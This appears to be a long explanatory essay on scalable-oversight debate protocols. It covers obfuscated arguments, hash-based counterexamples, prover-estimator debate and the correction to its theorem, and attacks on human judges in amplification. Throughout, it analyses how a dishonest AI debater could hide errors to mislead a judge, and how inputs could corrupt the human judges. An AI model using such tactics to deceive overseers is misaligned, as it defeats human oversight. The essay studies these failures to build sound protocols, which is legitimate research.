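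Some reasoning may not seem to break down into such steps. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* answers this objection with the extended Church–Turing thesis, a widely held conjecture in computer science, which implies that any ordinary computer can simulate any other computation with at most a polynomial slowdown. Human judgement and an AI system's reasoning are both computations, so a version of the AI's reasoning that people can judge should be at most polynomially longer than the original. However, even a modest polynomial can make that version too long to write, since squaring the length turns a million steps into a trillion. A model might also answer quickly using heuristics it learned from its training data, while a justification that people could check might be about as long as the training set.

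Recursion would shorten what A has to write, but it would also let obfuscated arguments back in. Suppose an AI system solves a problem in 1,000 steps that people can't judge, and each step takes another 1,000 to justify to a person. Doubly-efficient debate requires A to write all million steps. In a recursive version, A would write the first 1,000, B would pick one, and A would justify only that one, for a total of 2,000. But if A hides one wrong answer among 1,000 that neither debater can settle, B has to check all of them, which again takes a million steps.

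## Challenge questions with hidden answers, and the hash function that defeats them

Recursion would save a lot of writing, so Jonah Brown-Cohen, first author on the doubly-efficient debate paper, looked for a way to rescue it. In his June 2024 post, *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, the second debater may ask the first a test question and keep the answer hidden. The post also breaks this repair with a counterexample based on a cryptographic hash function, and shows that a natural way around the counterexample fails too.

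### Human judgement and the AI's heuristics

In doubly-efficient debate, the only oracle is human judgement, H. The recursive model adds a second oracle, D, which stands for whatever the AI system can answer quickly with its own heuristics. Both oracles answer a question with "yes", "no" or "I don't know". D can answer everything that H can, and more. The model also assumes that a known program can reach any of D's answers by a longer route that consults only H, in a number of steps that depends on the length of the question.

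In the earlier example, recursion cut the writing from a million steps to 2,000. The saving grows with more layers between the person and the AI system, provided each oracle's answers can be reproduced using the one below. If each layer takes t steps, A writes about kt steps for k layers instead of tᵏ. If t is 1,000 and there are five layers, that is 5,000 steps instead of a million billion.

B finds the step to challenge by comparing A's record with D's answers. If A has written "no" where D answers "yes", B picks that step. But if A writes "no" next to a question to which D answers "I don't know", B can't tell whether A is wrong, because B consults the same D. A can therefore hide one wrong answer among 1,000 and force B to check every step.

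B can tell that A is bluffing because D doesn't have the answers that A claims to have. But the judge can't consult D, and hears only that A claims an ability and B denies it. The repair lets B prove that A is bluffing.

### Planting a question

In the factoring example from Barnes and Christiano, A falsely claims that x, the product of two large secret primes, has no factor in any of a series of intervals. To expose the bluff, B multiplies two new primes of the same size. Because B chose the primes, B knows whether their product has a factor in a particular interval, and B puts that question to a fresh copy of A that has not seen the debate about x.

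With small numbers, B might multiply 43 by 47 and ask whether 2,021 has a prime factor between 40 and 45. If the copy says no, B produces 43, and the judge can check it with one division. If the primes have 300 digits each, the copy can't feasibly work out the answer, but a computer can still do the division instantly.

Cryptographers call secret information that makes a hard problem easy a trapdoor. The modified protocol uses such questions as follows:

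1. A writes out its steps, including an answer to every question it would put to D.
2. B either picks a step that it says is wrong, as before, or makes up a question along with secret information that allows B to answer it. B puts the question to a fresh copy of A.
3. If the copy gives an answer that B can show to be false, B may have the debate continue with the planted question. If B hasn't caught the copy in a false answer, B has to pick a step from A's record.
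4. The debate continues down the layers until it reaches a step that a person can judge.

If A can really answer questions of this kind, its copy passes the test and B gains nothing from planting one.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives two conditions for this to work. B must be able to produce a question and its answer together, even though D couldn't answer the question unaided. A must also be unable to tell planted questions from those in real debates. B could easily violate the second condition by accident. If B multiplied two random whole numbers instead of two large primes, three quarters of the products would be even. The copy would recognise those as tests and could admit ignorance there, while A kept bluffing in the real debate.

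If B could always meet both conditions, it could defeat any obfuscated argument.

### Two puzzles with the same hash function

A cryptographic hash function turns its input into a scrambled string of fixed length. Anyone can compute the output quickly, but for a good hash function, nobody knows how to find an input with a given output much faster than by trying inputs one by one. Proof-of-work puzzles use this to make a computer do work, for example before it can send an email. Practical versions require only that the output begin with a certain number of zeros, so a solver succeeds after a moderate number of attempts.

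In the version that defeats the repair, the solver receives a string x and must find a string w so that hashing x and w together gives a fixed output, such as all zeros. A proposed solution is easy to check. To plant a question, B needs an x for which it already knows a suitable w.

Suppose x, w and the output are all three-digit numbers, and the puzzle requires an output of 000. B tries x = 417 and w = 266 and gets 583, so B has to try another pair. About one pair in 1,000 gives 000, so B can find one by trial and error. With 128-bit strings, B would need about 3.4 × 10³⁸ attempts, which would take around ten trillion years at a billion billion attempts per second. B can choose x as well as w, but finding even one pair that works is still this hard, so the first condition fails.

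A liar could use this puzzle in much the same way as the factoring problem, by dividing the possible values of w into 1,000 ranges and claiming that none of them contains a solution. If the hash behaves like a random function and w is as long as the output, a given x has at least one solution about 63% of the time. Neither debater can find out whether a solution exists, and B has no planted question that would expose A's claim to know.

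A small change to the puzzle makes planting easy. The solver now receives both x and a target y, and has to find w such that hashing x and w gives y. B again picks 417 and 266 and gets 583, but this time presents 417 and 583 as the question and keeps 266 secret, so B needs only one attempt. The target depends on the other two numbers, but at full size nobody who sees only x and y can feasibly tell them from two random strings, so both conditions hold.

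| | Fixed target | Target supplied with the question |
|---|---|---|
| The solver receives | x | x and y |
| The solver must find | w such that the hash of x and w is all zeros | w such that the hash of x and w is y |
| To plant a question, B must | search for a pair that happens to give all zeros | pick x and w, then compute y |
| Attempts for 128-bit strings | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1 |

The solver faces the same kind of search in both puzzles, but in the second, B, who sets the question, can choose the solution first and fit the target to it. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives this flexibility as one possible reason planting works for some problems.

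It also accounts for some well-known cases. In the satisfiability problem, the solver has to make a long list of conditions true, each of the form "a, or not b, or c". B can decide in advance which letters are true, then place the word "not" so that every condition holds. In the clique problem, the solver looks in a network for a large group whose members are all connected to each other. B can pick the group first and add any missing connections.

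It is less clear how to do this for most tasks. Suppose a program works out what a contract x requires after a series of events w, and the question is whether any series of events could lead to the outcome y. B can invent some events, run the program and use the result as y. But if B invents them at random, most of the outcomes may be ones that no real dispute would involve, and the copy could recognise the test. The hash function avoids this problem because almost any choice of x and w gives an output that looks random. For an ordinary program, nobody knows in general how to choose x and w so that the questions look like those in real debates.

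### Short routes and long routes

Planting doesn't work for every problem, but one could restrict debate to problems where it does. Each question of the form "is there a w that this checking program accepts?" has a mirror image, "is there a w that this checking program rejects?" A natural restriction is to require that the two come up equally often in debates, up to a polynomial factor.

B could then plant questions without any search. B would pick any x and w and run the checking program on them, then ask the original question if the program accepted and the mirror image if it rejected. The answer would be yes either way, with w as the proof. The planted questions might be somewhat more or less common than the real ones, but B could correct for this by discarding some of them.

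The restriction fails even for an ordinary problem like finding a short route. The question is whether a map has a route between two given places that is at most 10 km long and visits no junction twice. The checking program measures a proposed route. If B picks an 8 km route, B asks whether there is a route of at most 10 km, and if B picks a 12 km route, B asks whether there is one of more than 10 km.

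A computer can answer the first question quickly by working outwards from the start and always extending the shortest route found so far. The second question asks for a long route, which is an NP-hard problem, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. On a map with 20 junctions, all directly connected, there are about 17 million billion routes between two given junctions. Better methods don't have to list them all, but every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. Answering the first question doesn't help answer the second, since a map can have both a short route and a long one.

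A debate about short routes would thus satisfy the restriction only if questions about long routes were also common. An honest debater would then have to answer questions that are intractable for any debater with limited computing power. The restriction makes planting easy, but it excludes these debaters, for whom the repair was meant.

### When the copy says it doesn't know

A reader of the post raised a simpler objection. When B plants a question, the fresh copy could just answer "I don't know", which gives B no false answer to attack.

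The rules can't treat every such answer as a defeat for A, because a dishonest B could then beat an honest A by planting a problem far harder than anything in A's record. The reader also pointed out that A might know the factors of x and still be unable to factor B's new number. For example, anyone who made x by multiplying two primes knows its factors, but that doesn't help them factor B's number. The copy would notice that it doesn't know the new number's factors, and could behave differently from A in the original debate.

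One of the researchers behind the post replied that the protocol would need a "coupling argument", a proof that the planted questions and the disputed ones are related in difficulty. If a copy kept saying "I don't know" to questions of provably similar difficulty, the judge could take this as evidence that A didn't know the disputed answers either. But the researchers did not know how to state such an assumption in a useful form, and they acknowledged in the reply that they could not make this protocol work. The objection applies even to factoring, where B can easily produce the questions, because they catch only a copy that is willing to bluff.

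### What the failed repair taught

The hash puzzle disproves the claim that B can always plant a suitable question. It doesn't rule out planted questions for satisfiability and other problems where B can start from the answer, although even there the argument about difficulty is still missing. The puzzle is also artificial, since cryptographers design hash functions to have no exploitable pattern. The post therefore asks for a more natural counterexample, in which an ordinary problem breaks down into hard subproblems that B can't plant. It also suggests that a future protocol could use the particular mix of questions that arises in practice, for example from the training data.

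Another reader wondered whether obfuscated arguments are possible only in special circumstances that researchers could learn to identify. A liar has to spread a small chance of error over many leaves, which is easy when the argument is about factors but may be hard for other subjects. The reader suggested trying to build such an argument about the primality test itself and seeing what obstacles arise.

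The author who replied thought that weak forms of obfuscation are common. If the task is to find the best of something, Alice can offer the best option she has found so far while knowing that more work would turn up a better one. In most such cases, Bob can win if he has more computing power. Developers could run the debate twice, giving each side the extra computing power once, and see whether the answer changes. This doesn't work for factoring, where a debater has either found a factor or made almost no progress. A general fix would require showing that such a wide gap occurs only in problems with extra structure that the honest debater can use. The fixed-target hash puzzle has the same gap, but B can't use its only evident structure.

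A later paper, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), makes the need for structure more precise. It proves a lower bound on the number of questions that any protocol treating human judgement as a black box needs to find a flawed subclaim with a reasonable chance. The bound depends on how easily errors in the subclaims overturn the main claim. If the best available breakdown of a problem has two levels with 1,000 parts each, and a single wrong part is enough to make the whole claim false, the bound is on the order of a million questions, so recursion saves essentially nothing. Li and colleagues note that all earlier theoretical work on debate used the black-box model, and conclude that further progress will require protocols that go beyond it.

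The other way to avoid the million questions is to accept only arguments that a few errors can't overturn. Prover-estimator debate, a later protocol by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, does this and also drops the attempt to prove that A is bluffing. Instead, B states how likely each of A's subclaims is to be true, and A has to show where B's probabilities are wrong.

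## Prover-estimator debate and the error in its first theorem

Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras published in June 2025, is a recursive debate in which nobody has to find the false step in an obfuscated argument. One player, the prover, splits a claim into subclaims, and the other, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability of being true. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high, too low or about right, and the debate continues with that subclaim. The prover makes this choice, whereas in earlier recursive debates the opponent chose which subclaim to attack. If the prover has hidden an error that neither side can find, she doesn't know which of the estimator's probabilities are wrong.

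The main theorem in the first version of the paper contained an error. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed it, and joined the original authors on the July 2026 revision. The correction changes the condition an honest prover's argument must meet.

### Code review with probabilities

Brown-Cohen and colleagues call the prover Alice and the estimator Bob, and explain the idea with code review. Alice has written a large change to a program, and Bob must assess it. Even experienced reviewers find it hard to spot a bug by reading, but they can often tell where bugs are likely and ask for tests of those parts. If Alice supplies enough tests, Bob can doubt each one and still conclude that the code probably works.

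Suppose she instead puts all the logic into one giant function. Brown-Cohen and Irving point out that such code is probably full of bugs, and that whoever wrote it probably doesn't know where they are. Bob can give low probabilities to her claims about the function, and she can't reliably say which are too low.

### The rules and the payoffs

A debate has seven steps:

1. Alice says whether the main claim is true, and Bob gives a probability p that it is.
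2. Alice says whether p is too low, too high or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives each subclaim a probability. He can also say how the subclaims depend on each other, for example that exactly one of them is false.
4. A random source that both players trust draws "true" or "false" for every subclaim, following Bob's probabilities. A fixed rule works out whether those answers make the claim true.
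5. The result counts as 1 if the claim comes out true and 0 if it comes out false. If Alice said "too low", she receives the round's stake times (result − p). If she said "too high", she receives the stake times (p − result), and if she said "about right", she receives nothing. Bob loses whatever Alice gains.
6. Alice picks one subclaim. It becomes the claim for the next round, and Bob's probability for it becomes the new p.
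7. In the last round, a person judges the remaining claim, and this answer replaces the result of the draw.

Step 5 checks whether Bob's probabilities for the subclaims agree with the one he gave for the claim. The person only has to judge one small claim at the end.

The rounds count down from d to 0, and the stake in round k is rᵏ. The reward ratio r is less than 1, so the stakes grow by a factor of 1/r each round and reach 1 in the last. Alice also receives an initial reward of rᵈ⁺¹ times the probability that Bob assigned to her answer. In the corrected version, r is 1/ρ, where ρ measures how much an argument can magnify Bob's errors.

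### One round with an honest prover

Suppose Alice correctly says that her change works. She supports this with five true claims about tests, and the change counts as working if at least three of them hold. Let r be 1/2, with one split. The initial reward is then at most 1/4, the check on Bob's consistency has a stake of 1/2, and the human check has a stake of 1.

The table gives Alice's average payoffs for four things Bob might do. She always picks the test claim he has underrated most and says "too low" wherever his number is too low.

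| Bob's probability that the change works | His probability for each test claim | Initial reward | Consistency check | Human check | Alice's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 20% | 100% | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.45 |
| 20% | 90% | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.47 |
| 20% | 52% | 0.05 | 0 | 0.48 | 0.53 |

In the second row, Bob says the change probably fails but then admits that every test claim is true. The change therefore works in every draw, and Alice gains half of (1 − 0.2), or 0.4. In the last row, Bob stays consistent. For the change to fail in 80% of draws, three of the five claims must fail in each of those draws, so each claim fails 48% of the time on average. Alice picks one and the person confirms that it is true, so she gains 0.48.

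In the third row, Bob spreads his error over both checks. If each claim fails in 10% of draws, three or more can fail together in at most 16.7% of draws, and the row is calculated as if Bob reaches that maximum. He still loses more than he would by telling the truth at the start.

### One round with an obfuscating prover

Now suppose the change is broken and Alice claims that it works. She splits this claim into ten subclaims that must all hold. Exactly one is false, and neither player can tell which.

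Bob gives the main claim 0% and each subclaim 90%, and he specifies that exactly one subclaim fails in every draw. The change therefore fails in every draw, as he said it would, and Alice gains nothing from the consistency check. She must then pick a subclaim. If she says 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 in nine cases out of ten and loses 0.9 in the tenth, which averages zero. Saying "too high" swaps the gains and losses, so it also averages zero. Her initial reward is also zero, because Bob gave her answer a probability of zero.

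If she splits the chosen subclaim into ten again, Bob can give each part 99%. She almost always picks a true part, where his estimate is off by only one percentage point. Bob only has to be suitably unsure about where the flaw is, and never has to find it.

A judge can't tell who is right from a single debate of this kind, because Alice comes out slightly ahead in nine debates out of ten if she says "too low". Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the payoff in any one debate is an imperfect sign of who was right. Their guarantees are about average payoffs, which are what training responds to.

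### What stability requires

Bob might also give low probabilities to the parts of an honest argument. Honest Alice can correct him if there is at least one subclaim on which he is clearly wrong. There is such a subclaim if her argument is stable, meaning that small errors about the subclaims can't greatly affect the main claim.

A subclaim's marginal probability is its overall probability, without knowing how the other draws came out. Suppose that Bob's marginal probability for every subclaim is within δ of the correct value, which is 1 for a true subclaim and 0 for a false one. The argument is ρ-stable if, however Bob makes the subclaims depend on each other,

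|probability that the draws make the claim true − correct value| ≤ ρδ.

For an argument whose subclaims are all true, the value of ρ depends on how many of them can fail before the conclusion does:

| Rule for the main claim | Smallest ρ | Effect if Bob underrates each of five subclaims by 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| It fails only if all subclaims fail | 1 | Up to 10 points |
| It fails if a majority fail | Below 2 | Up to 16.7 points |
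| It fails if any one fails | The number of subclaims | Up to 50 points |

The last rule describes a proof that needs every step. If five steps each fail in 10% of draws and no two fail in the same draw, the proof fails in 50% of draws. For all of these rules, ρ is at least 1 because Bob can always make all the subclaims fail together.

Long proofs are affected most. Suppose a correct proof has 1,000 steps, and Alice splits it into ten parts, each part into ten, and each of those into ten. Bob can give the whole proof a 0% probability of being correct, each tenth 90%, each hundredth 99% and each step 99.9%. These probabilities are consistent at every level if only one part at each level can be wrong at a time. Alice gains nothing until the person confirms one step, and then she gains 0.001.

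If the proof had one hidden false step instead, Bob could give the same numbers and Alice would average zero. The rules therefore barely distinguish the honest proof from the obfuscated one. Setting r to 1/10 would restore Alice's guarantee, but only at 1/10,000 of the final stake. A training signal that small is of little use, since a developer could do about as well by checking steps at random.

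Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider stability a natural requirement when people's judgements are imprecise. Scientists who combine many studies often leave out each study in turn and check whether the overall result changes. If dropping one drug trial reverses the conclusion, they have reason to distrust that conclusion even if they can't say what is wrong with the trial.

### Why an honest prover with a stable argument wins

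Let eₖ be the size of Bob's error about the claim in round k. Honest Alice says in which direction he is wrong, gives a stable argument, and picks the subclaim on which he is most wrong. His error there is eₖ₋₁. Stability means that the draws misjudge the current claim with probability at most ρeₖ₋₁, so her average gain in the round is at least

rᵏ(eₖ − ρeₖ₋₁).

This can be negative, because Bob may have been consistent, or may even have given the subclaims probabilities that make his earlier mistake look smaller than it was. But he can do either only by being wrong about a subclaim, and the next stake is larger. Because r is 1/ρ, the most Alice can lose this way, rᵏρeₖ₋₁, equals rᵏ⁻¹eₖ₋₁, which is what she gains on that subclaim in the next round. The person's answer settles the last round, where Alice gains e₀.

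Adding up the rounds cancels the intermediate errors and leaves at least rᵈe_d, where e_d is Bob's error about the main claim. The initial reward adds rᵈ⁺¹(1 − e_d), so Alice's total is never below rᵈ⁺¹. In the example with five tests, this minimum is 0.25, the amount she received when Bob told the truth.

This holds however much computing power Bob has. It requires the person to judge the last claim correctly, and a consistent bias in their judgment could invalidate the result. Alice must also know the answers to her subclaims. Irving explained in the discussion of his post with Brown-Cohen that, without this condition, the polynomials from the single-prover theorem could make an argument stable by supplying plenty of redundant evidence, even if Alice couldn't work out any of it.

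Each level reduces the guarantee by a factor of ρ, whereas it multiplies the number of leaves by the number of subclaims. With five subclaims at each of ten levels, there are about 9.8 million leaves. If every subclaim depends on a majority of its five parts, a ρ of 2 is enough and Alice's minimum is 1/2,048. If every subclaim needs all five parts, ρ is 5 and the minimum is about one in 49 million.

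### Why the estimator can keep up with a dishonest prover

Bob can't compute the true answers to hard subclaims, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that he only needs probabilities that Alice can't tell from the truth. This means that any test built from her own strategy gives nearly the same average result on answers drawn from his probabilities as on the real answers. If Alice can't do better than chance at saying where he is wrong, she gains almost nothing by objecting.

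The proof constructs these probabilities by online gradient descent, a method that makes a small correction after each mistake:

1. Start by treating every combination of answers to the subclaims as equally likely.
2. Look for a test, built from Alice's strategy, whose average result differs by at least δ between Bob's answers and the true ones.
3. Shift Bob's probabilities slightly in the direction that reduces the difference, then rescale them so that they are valid probabilities.
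4. Repeat until no such test is left.

For example, suppose that Bob gives every claim about a piece of code a probability of 90%, and that Alice is usually right when she says this is too high for claims about date handling. Bob can run Alice's strategy on each claim and lower his probability where she would object. He can therefore use anything Alice knows about his errors, and the resulting Bob is a fairly small computation that repeatedly runs Alice's strategy.

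A standard theorem about online gradient descent limits the number of corrections to a constant multiple of 2ᵠ/δ², where q is the number of subclaims and 2ᵠ is the number of possible combinations of answers. Each correction involves all the combinations, so Bob's total work grows with 2²ᵠ/δ². For δ = 0.01, that is about 10 million when q = 5 and about 10 billion when q = 10, leaving out constants and some smaller factors. The number of subclaims per round therefore has to stay small, although the full argument can be very long. δ also has to be small compared with honest Alice's minimum reward, which makes deeper debates take more computation.

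So "comparable effort" in the theorem means that Bob's work doesn't grow with the size of the whole tree, though it could still be far more than Alice's. No one can run the construction as written, because each correction requires the true answers, which can take exponential time to compute. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but a developer would have to rely on training to find him.

With such a Bob, Alice's average reward is at most rᵈ⁺¹ times the share of questions she answers correctly, plus a small error term. If rᵈ⁺¹ is 0.25 and she answers 80% of questions correctly, she gets about 0.20 or less. An Alice who always answers correctly with stable arguments gets at least 0.25, so lying lowers her reward. This half of the proof does not use stability, so obfuscated arguments fail no matter how fragile they are.

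### Why the prover commits first

In one half of the proof, honest Alice can fix her strategy in advance because it works against every Bob. In the other half, Bob's strategy corrects only the mistakes that one particular Alice can detect. If he had to choose first, a different Alice might notice errors that the original one had missed.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore use a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower then chooses the best response. They prove that if stable arguments exist and Alice knows the answers to the subclaims, she answers almost all questions correctly in every such equilibrium where she is the leader. If these conditions fail, her average payoff falls below a known level, so developers could check her payoff to see whether training had worked.

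To approximate this order in training, they recommend updating Bob several times for every update to Alice, so that each change to Alice reflects her results against a Bob who has adapted to her current strategy. They also suggest taking Bob's estimates from the probabilities that a language model assigns to its possible answers. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou tried to train language models on the protocol.

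### The mistake in the definition of stability

The first version of the paper defined stability with conditional probabilities, which take earlier draws into account. Suppose exactly one of two subclaims is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. Each has a 50% marginal probability of being true. But if the first is drawn as true, the conditional probability that the second is true is 0%.

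The original definition had two parameters, ε and ρ, with ρ below 1. The argument was stable if every change to Bob's conditional probabilities that was smaller than ε for all possible results of the earlier draws moved the probability of the main claim by less than ρε. The reward ratio was ε(1 − ρ)/4.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues say in a footnote that this definition made the main theorem wrong, and that the new one limits changes in marginal probabilities instead. They don't say which half of the proof failed, but the original rules suggest one place where it could have. When Alice picked a subclaim, Bob had to defend in the next round his probability for it conditional on the answers drawn for the earlier subclaims. Those answers were drawn at random and might be false.

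Suppose neither player can do better than chance on some hard yes-or-no question. Alice claims that ten questions don't all have the same answer, then presents ten rewordings of the hard question. Bob sees that her claim is false and gives it a probability of 0%. To be consistent, he has to make all ten draws agree. He gives "yes" a 50% probability for the first question, and after a "yes" he gives it 100% for each of the others.

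Alice now picks the second question and says that 100% is too high. The real answer is independent of the draw, so it is "no" half the time, and she gains half of the next stake on average. If the draw came out "no", she says that 0% is too low and gains the same amount, again without knowing anything about the answer.

If Bob protects himself by giving each question a probability of 50% regardless of the earlier draws, then to be consistent he must give Alice's false claim a probability of 99.8%, because ten independent draws all agree only once in 512 times. Alice would then collect almost the whole initial reward, as if her claim were true. Bob fails either way, so this is a counterexample to soundness.

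Marginal probabilities avoid this problem. Bob can make all ten draws agree, which matches his 0% for the main claim, and still defend 50% for whichever question Alice picks, so she can again only guess.

The change makes honest Alice's task harder. Suppose her claim needs ten subclaims, all of them true, and Bob gives each a marginal probability of 90% while specifying that exactly one fails in every draw. If the first nine subclaims come out true in a draw, his conditional probability for the tenth is 0%. Under the old rules Alice could have attacked the 0%, but now she can attack only the 90%, so her argument has to hold however Bob makes the subclaims depend on each other. The table compares the largest effect Bob can have under each definition if he underrates true subclaims by at most 10 points.

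| Argument | Limit on conditional probabilities | Limit on marginal probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Needs all ten subclaims | Fails in up to 65% of draws | Fails in up to 100% of draws |
| Needs three of five subclaims | Fails in up to 0.9% of draws | Fails in up to 16.7% of draws |

The corrected condition is considerably stricter, particularly for arguments that rely on redundancy. Under the old definition, an argument could shrink Bob's errors as they moved up the argument. Now it can at best keep them from growing much, and the rising stakes have to make up for any growth.

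The theorem stood uncorrected for about 13 months. Its authors had made some effort to check the proof by computer, since they thank the proof-checking language Lean for exposing gaps in one author's understanding of earlier versions. The protocol needed only a modest change, but anyone who relied on the published guarantee in the meantime was relying on a false statement.

### Stability from independent evidence

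The first version also contained a theorem about where stable arguments come from. In 1956, John von Neumann proposed building reliable machines from unreliable parts by copying each part several times and taking a majority vote. The theorem adapts this method to debate, where the copies are separate pieces of evidence for the same fact.

Suppose each piece of evidence is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others. A majority vote of five pieces is then wrong 0.9% of the time, and a majority vote of 25 is wrong less than once in 5 million. The construction takes a vote at every level of the argument, so the number of pieces needed multiplies with each level. With five copies at each of four levels, every human judgement in the original argument needs 5⁴, or 625, independent pieces of evidence. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that the number of pieces required grows exponentially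 with the depth of the debate, but that the result is stable in the original sense.

That proof depends on the conditional definition, under which each piece of evidence stays reliable whatever happens to the others, so a majority is very unlikely to fail. When only the marginal probabilities limit Bob, he can make three of five pieces fail together. Redundancy still helps in a single majority vote, where ρ stays below 2. But an argument that needs ten such votes to come out right can magnify his errors by a factor of almost 17, compared with 10 for a plain argument with ten necessary steps. Adding evidence to every step of a long proof therefore doesn't make it stable under the stricter condition.

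Even under the original definition, the stability construction depends on the evidence being independent, and the judge can't establish this by asking people about each piece. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, a forum note whose author asks others to check the reasoning, analyzes what happens when the evidence isn't independent. Suppose all the pieces rely on the same source, which is wrong 10% of the time. Each piece looks as reliable as before, but they are all wrong at the same time, so the majority is wrong 10% of the time no matter how many pieces there are.

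Even if the errors of any two pieces of evidence have a correlation of only 0.01, the standard formula for the variance of an average implies that no amount of evidence is worth more than 100 independent pieces. The note suggests estimating the correlation from many past debates and distrusting the vote when it is too high, but a dishonest prover could build up a good record first.

This affects safety as well as usefulness. Taking majority votes slightly changes the question, and the new question is guaranteed to have the same answer as the original only if the evidence is independent. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that one must know the evidence is independent to trust the result, and they leave open how a judge could find out.

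### Whether the protocol solves the original problem

Barnes was impressed by the formal work but didn't think it should much change people's views on whether such arguments are a problem. In comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, she called the paper's title, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, a bit misleading and said she believed the authors would change it. The revised version keeps the title, although its abstract claims only to "mitigate" the problem.

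Her main objection is that the protocol doesn't solve the examples in the 2020 post she wrote with Christiano. In the RSA-2048 debate, Bob can defeat the dishonest argument by spreading his doubt over the ranges of possible factors. But he can spread it in the same way over the steps of the honest debater's primality proof, all of which have to be right. The protocol therefore gives little or no reward to either argument, whereas a solution would reward the honest proof and reject the dishonest search for factors.

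When another reader asked which claims might lack a stable argument, Barnes answered that the definition rules out every argument in which errors can accumulate, including any proof that needs all its steps. She was describing the first version, which required an error in the main claim to be smaller than the largest error in a subclaim. The corrected version drops that requirement but uses ρ to penalize each increase in error, so it still doesn't cover long proofs.

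She would prefer a protocol that also accepts long, fragile arguments when the debaters could quickly tell which part was wrong, as they could in the primality proof.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues answer that stability is needed for usefulness, not for safety. If a true claim has no stable argument, the protocol fails to reward the honest prover, but it doesn't reward a dishonest one either. They regard this as necessary because the protocol can't separate true claims from false ones when both have unstable arguments. Alice also needs only one stable argument. She does worse with any unstable ones, so training should lead her to the stable one.

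The two sides agree on more than the dispute over the title suggests. Irving told Barnes he agreed with her, and the post says that the paper doesn't settle whether most questions have stable arguments in practice. Pfau was less convinced by Barnes's assessment. He suggested that most people who knew about obfuscated arguments had seen them as a threat to soundness too, so the new result should matter a good deal to them. He also asked whether her real concern was that the proof only shows that a small Bob exists, which might be too weak to matter in practice.

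The answer about safety is correct but limited. A dishonest prover no longer gains anything on average from obfuscation, but soundness alone is easy to achieve, so the protocol's value depends on how many important questions have stable arguments that an AI system can find. Nobody has measured this. Li and colleagues' lower bound also suggests that no protocol can remove the restriction to stable arguments while it treats human judgement as a black box. Barnes's proposal would also need to draw on how the debaters know that a lemma is right.

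## When the human judge is wrong: bias and corrupting inputs

Debate and amplification both end with people answering small questions, so a counterexample can target human judgment instead of the protocol's rules. People may err at random, share a bias, or face a question that would mislead almost anyone. Christiano was working on these failures in amplification by 2016, and a reader raised a similar problem with prover-estimator debate in 2025.

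### Voting against random errors

Amplification compounds small risks. Suppose a person does something harmful on 1% of tasks, and one harmful helper is enough to spoil the combined result. A team of ten then fails 9.6% of the time, and a team of ten such teams fails 63% of the time. Christiano's remedy, reliability amplification, combines several copies of an agent that usually behaves well into a group that misbehaves less often than any one of them.

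The simplest method is a majority vote. If three people each err with probability ε, independently of each other, the majority errs with probability

3ε²(1 − ε) + ε³.

If each person errs independently with probability ε, a majority vote among three people fails with probability about 3ε². For ε = 1%, this is about 0.03%. If a team of ten such groups fails whenever any one group does, it fails about 0.3% of the time, and a vote among three of those teams fails about 0.003% of the time. Teamwork multiplies the risk by about ten, so combining it with voting reduces the risk only when ε is below 1/30, or about 3.3%.

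Most tasks have many acceptable answers, so there may be no majority answer. In Christiano's version, three copies of an agent talk, and each proposes an action. Each copy then votes for every proposal it approves of, and the group picks at random among those with the most votes. If each copy has a small chance ε of being bad, the chance that one of the three is bad is about 3ε. If the good copies can't tell which proposal is bad, the group picks it a third of the time, which brings the risk back to about ε. Any ability to spot a bad proposal lowers the risk further.

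Christiano also gives cases where the scheme fails. In one, each copy of an agent picks at random from 99 good answers and one bad one. If copies with good answers can't recognise each other's as good, no vote can reduce the risk of a bad answer below 1%. A bad copy that is much more capable than the others can also propose something harmful without the others noticing the harm. Long plans are difficult too, because after the group has taken one copy's first step, only that copy may know how to continue.

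### Questions that mislead everyone

The calculation for three voters assumed independent errors. If everyone errs on the same 1% of questions, the majority of a thousand voters is still wrong on 1%. On a question that misleads 60% of people, voting makes a wrong answer more likely, since the majority is wrong about 65% of the time with three voters and about 98% of the time with 101.

A correlation of 0.01 limits the value of extra evidence in prover-estimator debate, and the same correlation between voters' errors limits the value of extra votes. If each person is wrong 10% of the time, the majority can be wrong on up to 0.56% of questions, however many people vote, according to a bound in *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction*. The majority reaches that error rate if 0.56% of questions mislead just over half of the voters and the rest mislead 9.8% of them.

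The rarity of questions that mislead people offers little protection, because an adversary can search for them. Christiano imagines a clever argument that convinces him to sabotage the group's work. If ten copies of him read it, all ten become saboteurs. He calls such an input an attack. Other examples are threats, tricks, and bugs in the software a person uses to answer. A model that imitates people inherits these weaknesses, and a model rewarded for human approval may learn to exploit them.

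Security amplification is the problem of building a group that is harder to attack than any of its members. Christiano measures security by how hard it is to find an input that makes the group behave badly. If this difficulty grows with each round of amplification, attacks may still exist but be too hard for anyone to find.

### Showing each person less

Christiano's proposed repair, meta-execution, keeps any one person from seeing a whole question. A person receives a short message with pointers to other messages, which they can pass on without opening. To find the smallest number in a long list, for example, a person might see only that the list consists of a first number, [green], and a remainder, [purple]. Without seeing any of the numbers, they ask one copy for the smallest number in [purple] and another to compare the result with [green].

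In one example, a person fails badly on seeing the phrase "not playing solitaire". Meta-execution splits a sentence into words and gives each word to a copy of the person, who sees only that word and answers questions about it. Other copies work out the sentence's meaning from the answers. An attacker then has to create a situation that leads the copies to produce the phrase themselves, and the copies can make this harder by varying their wording at random.

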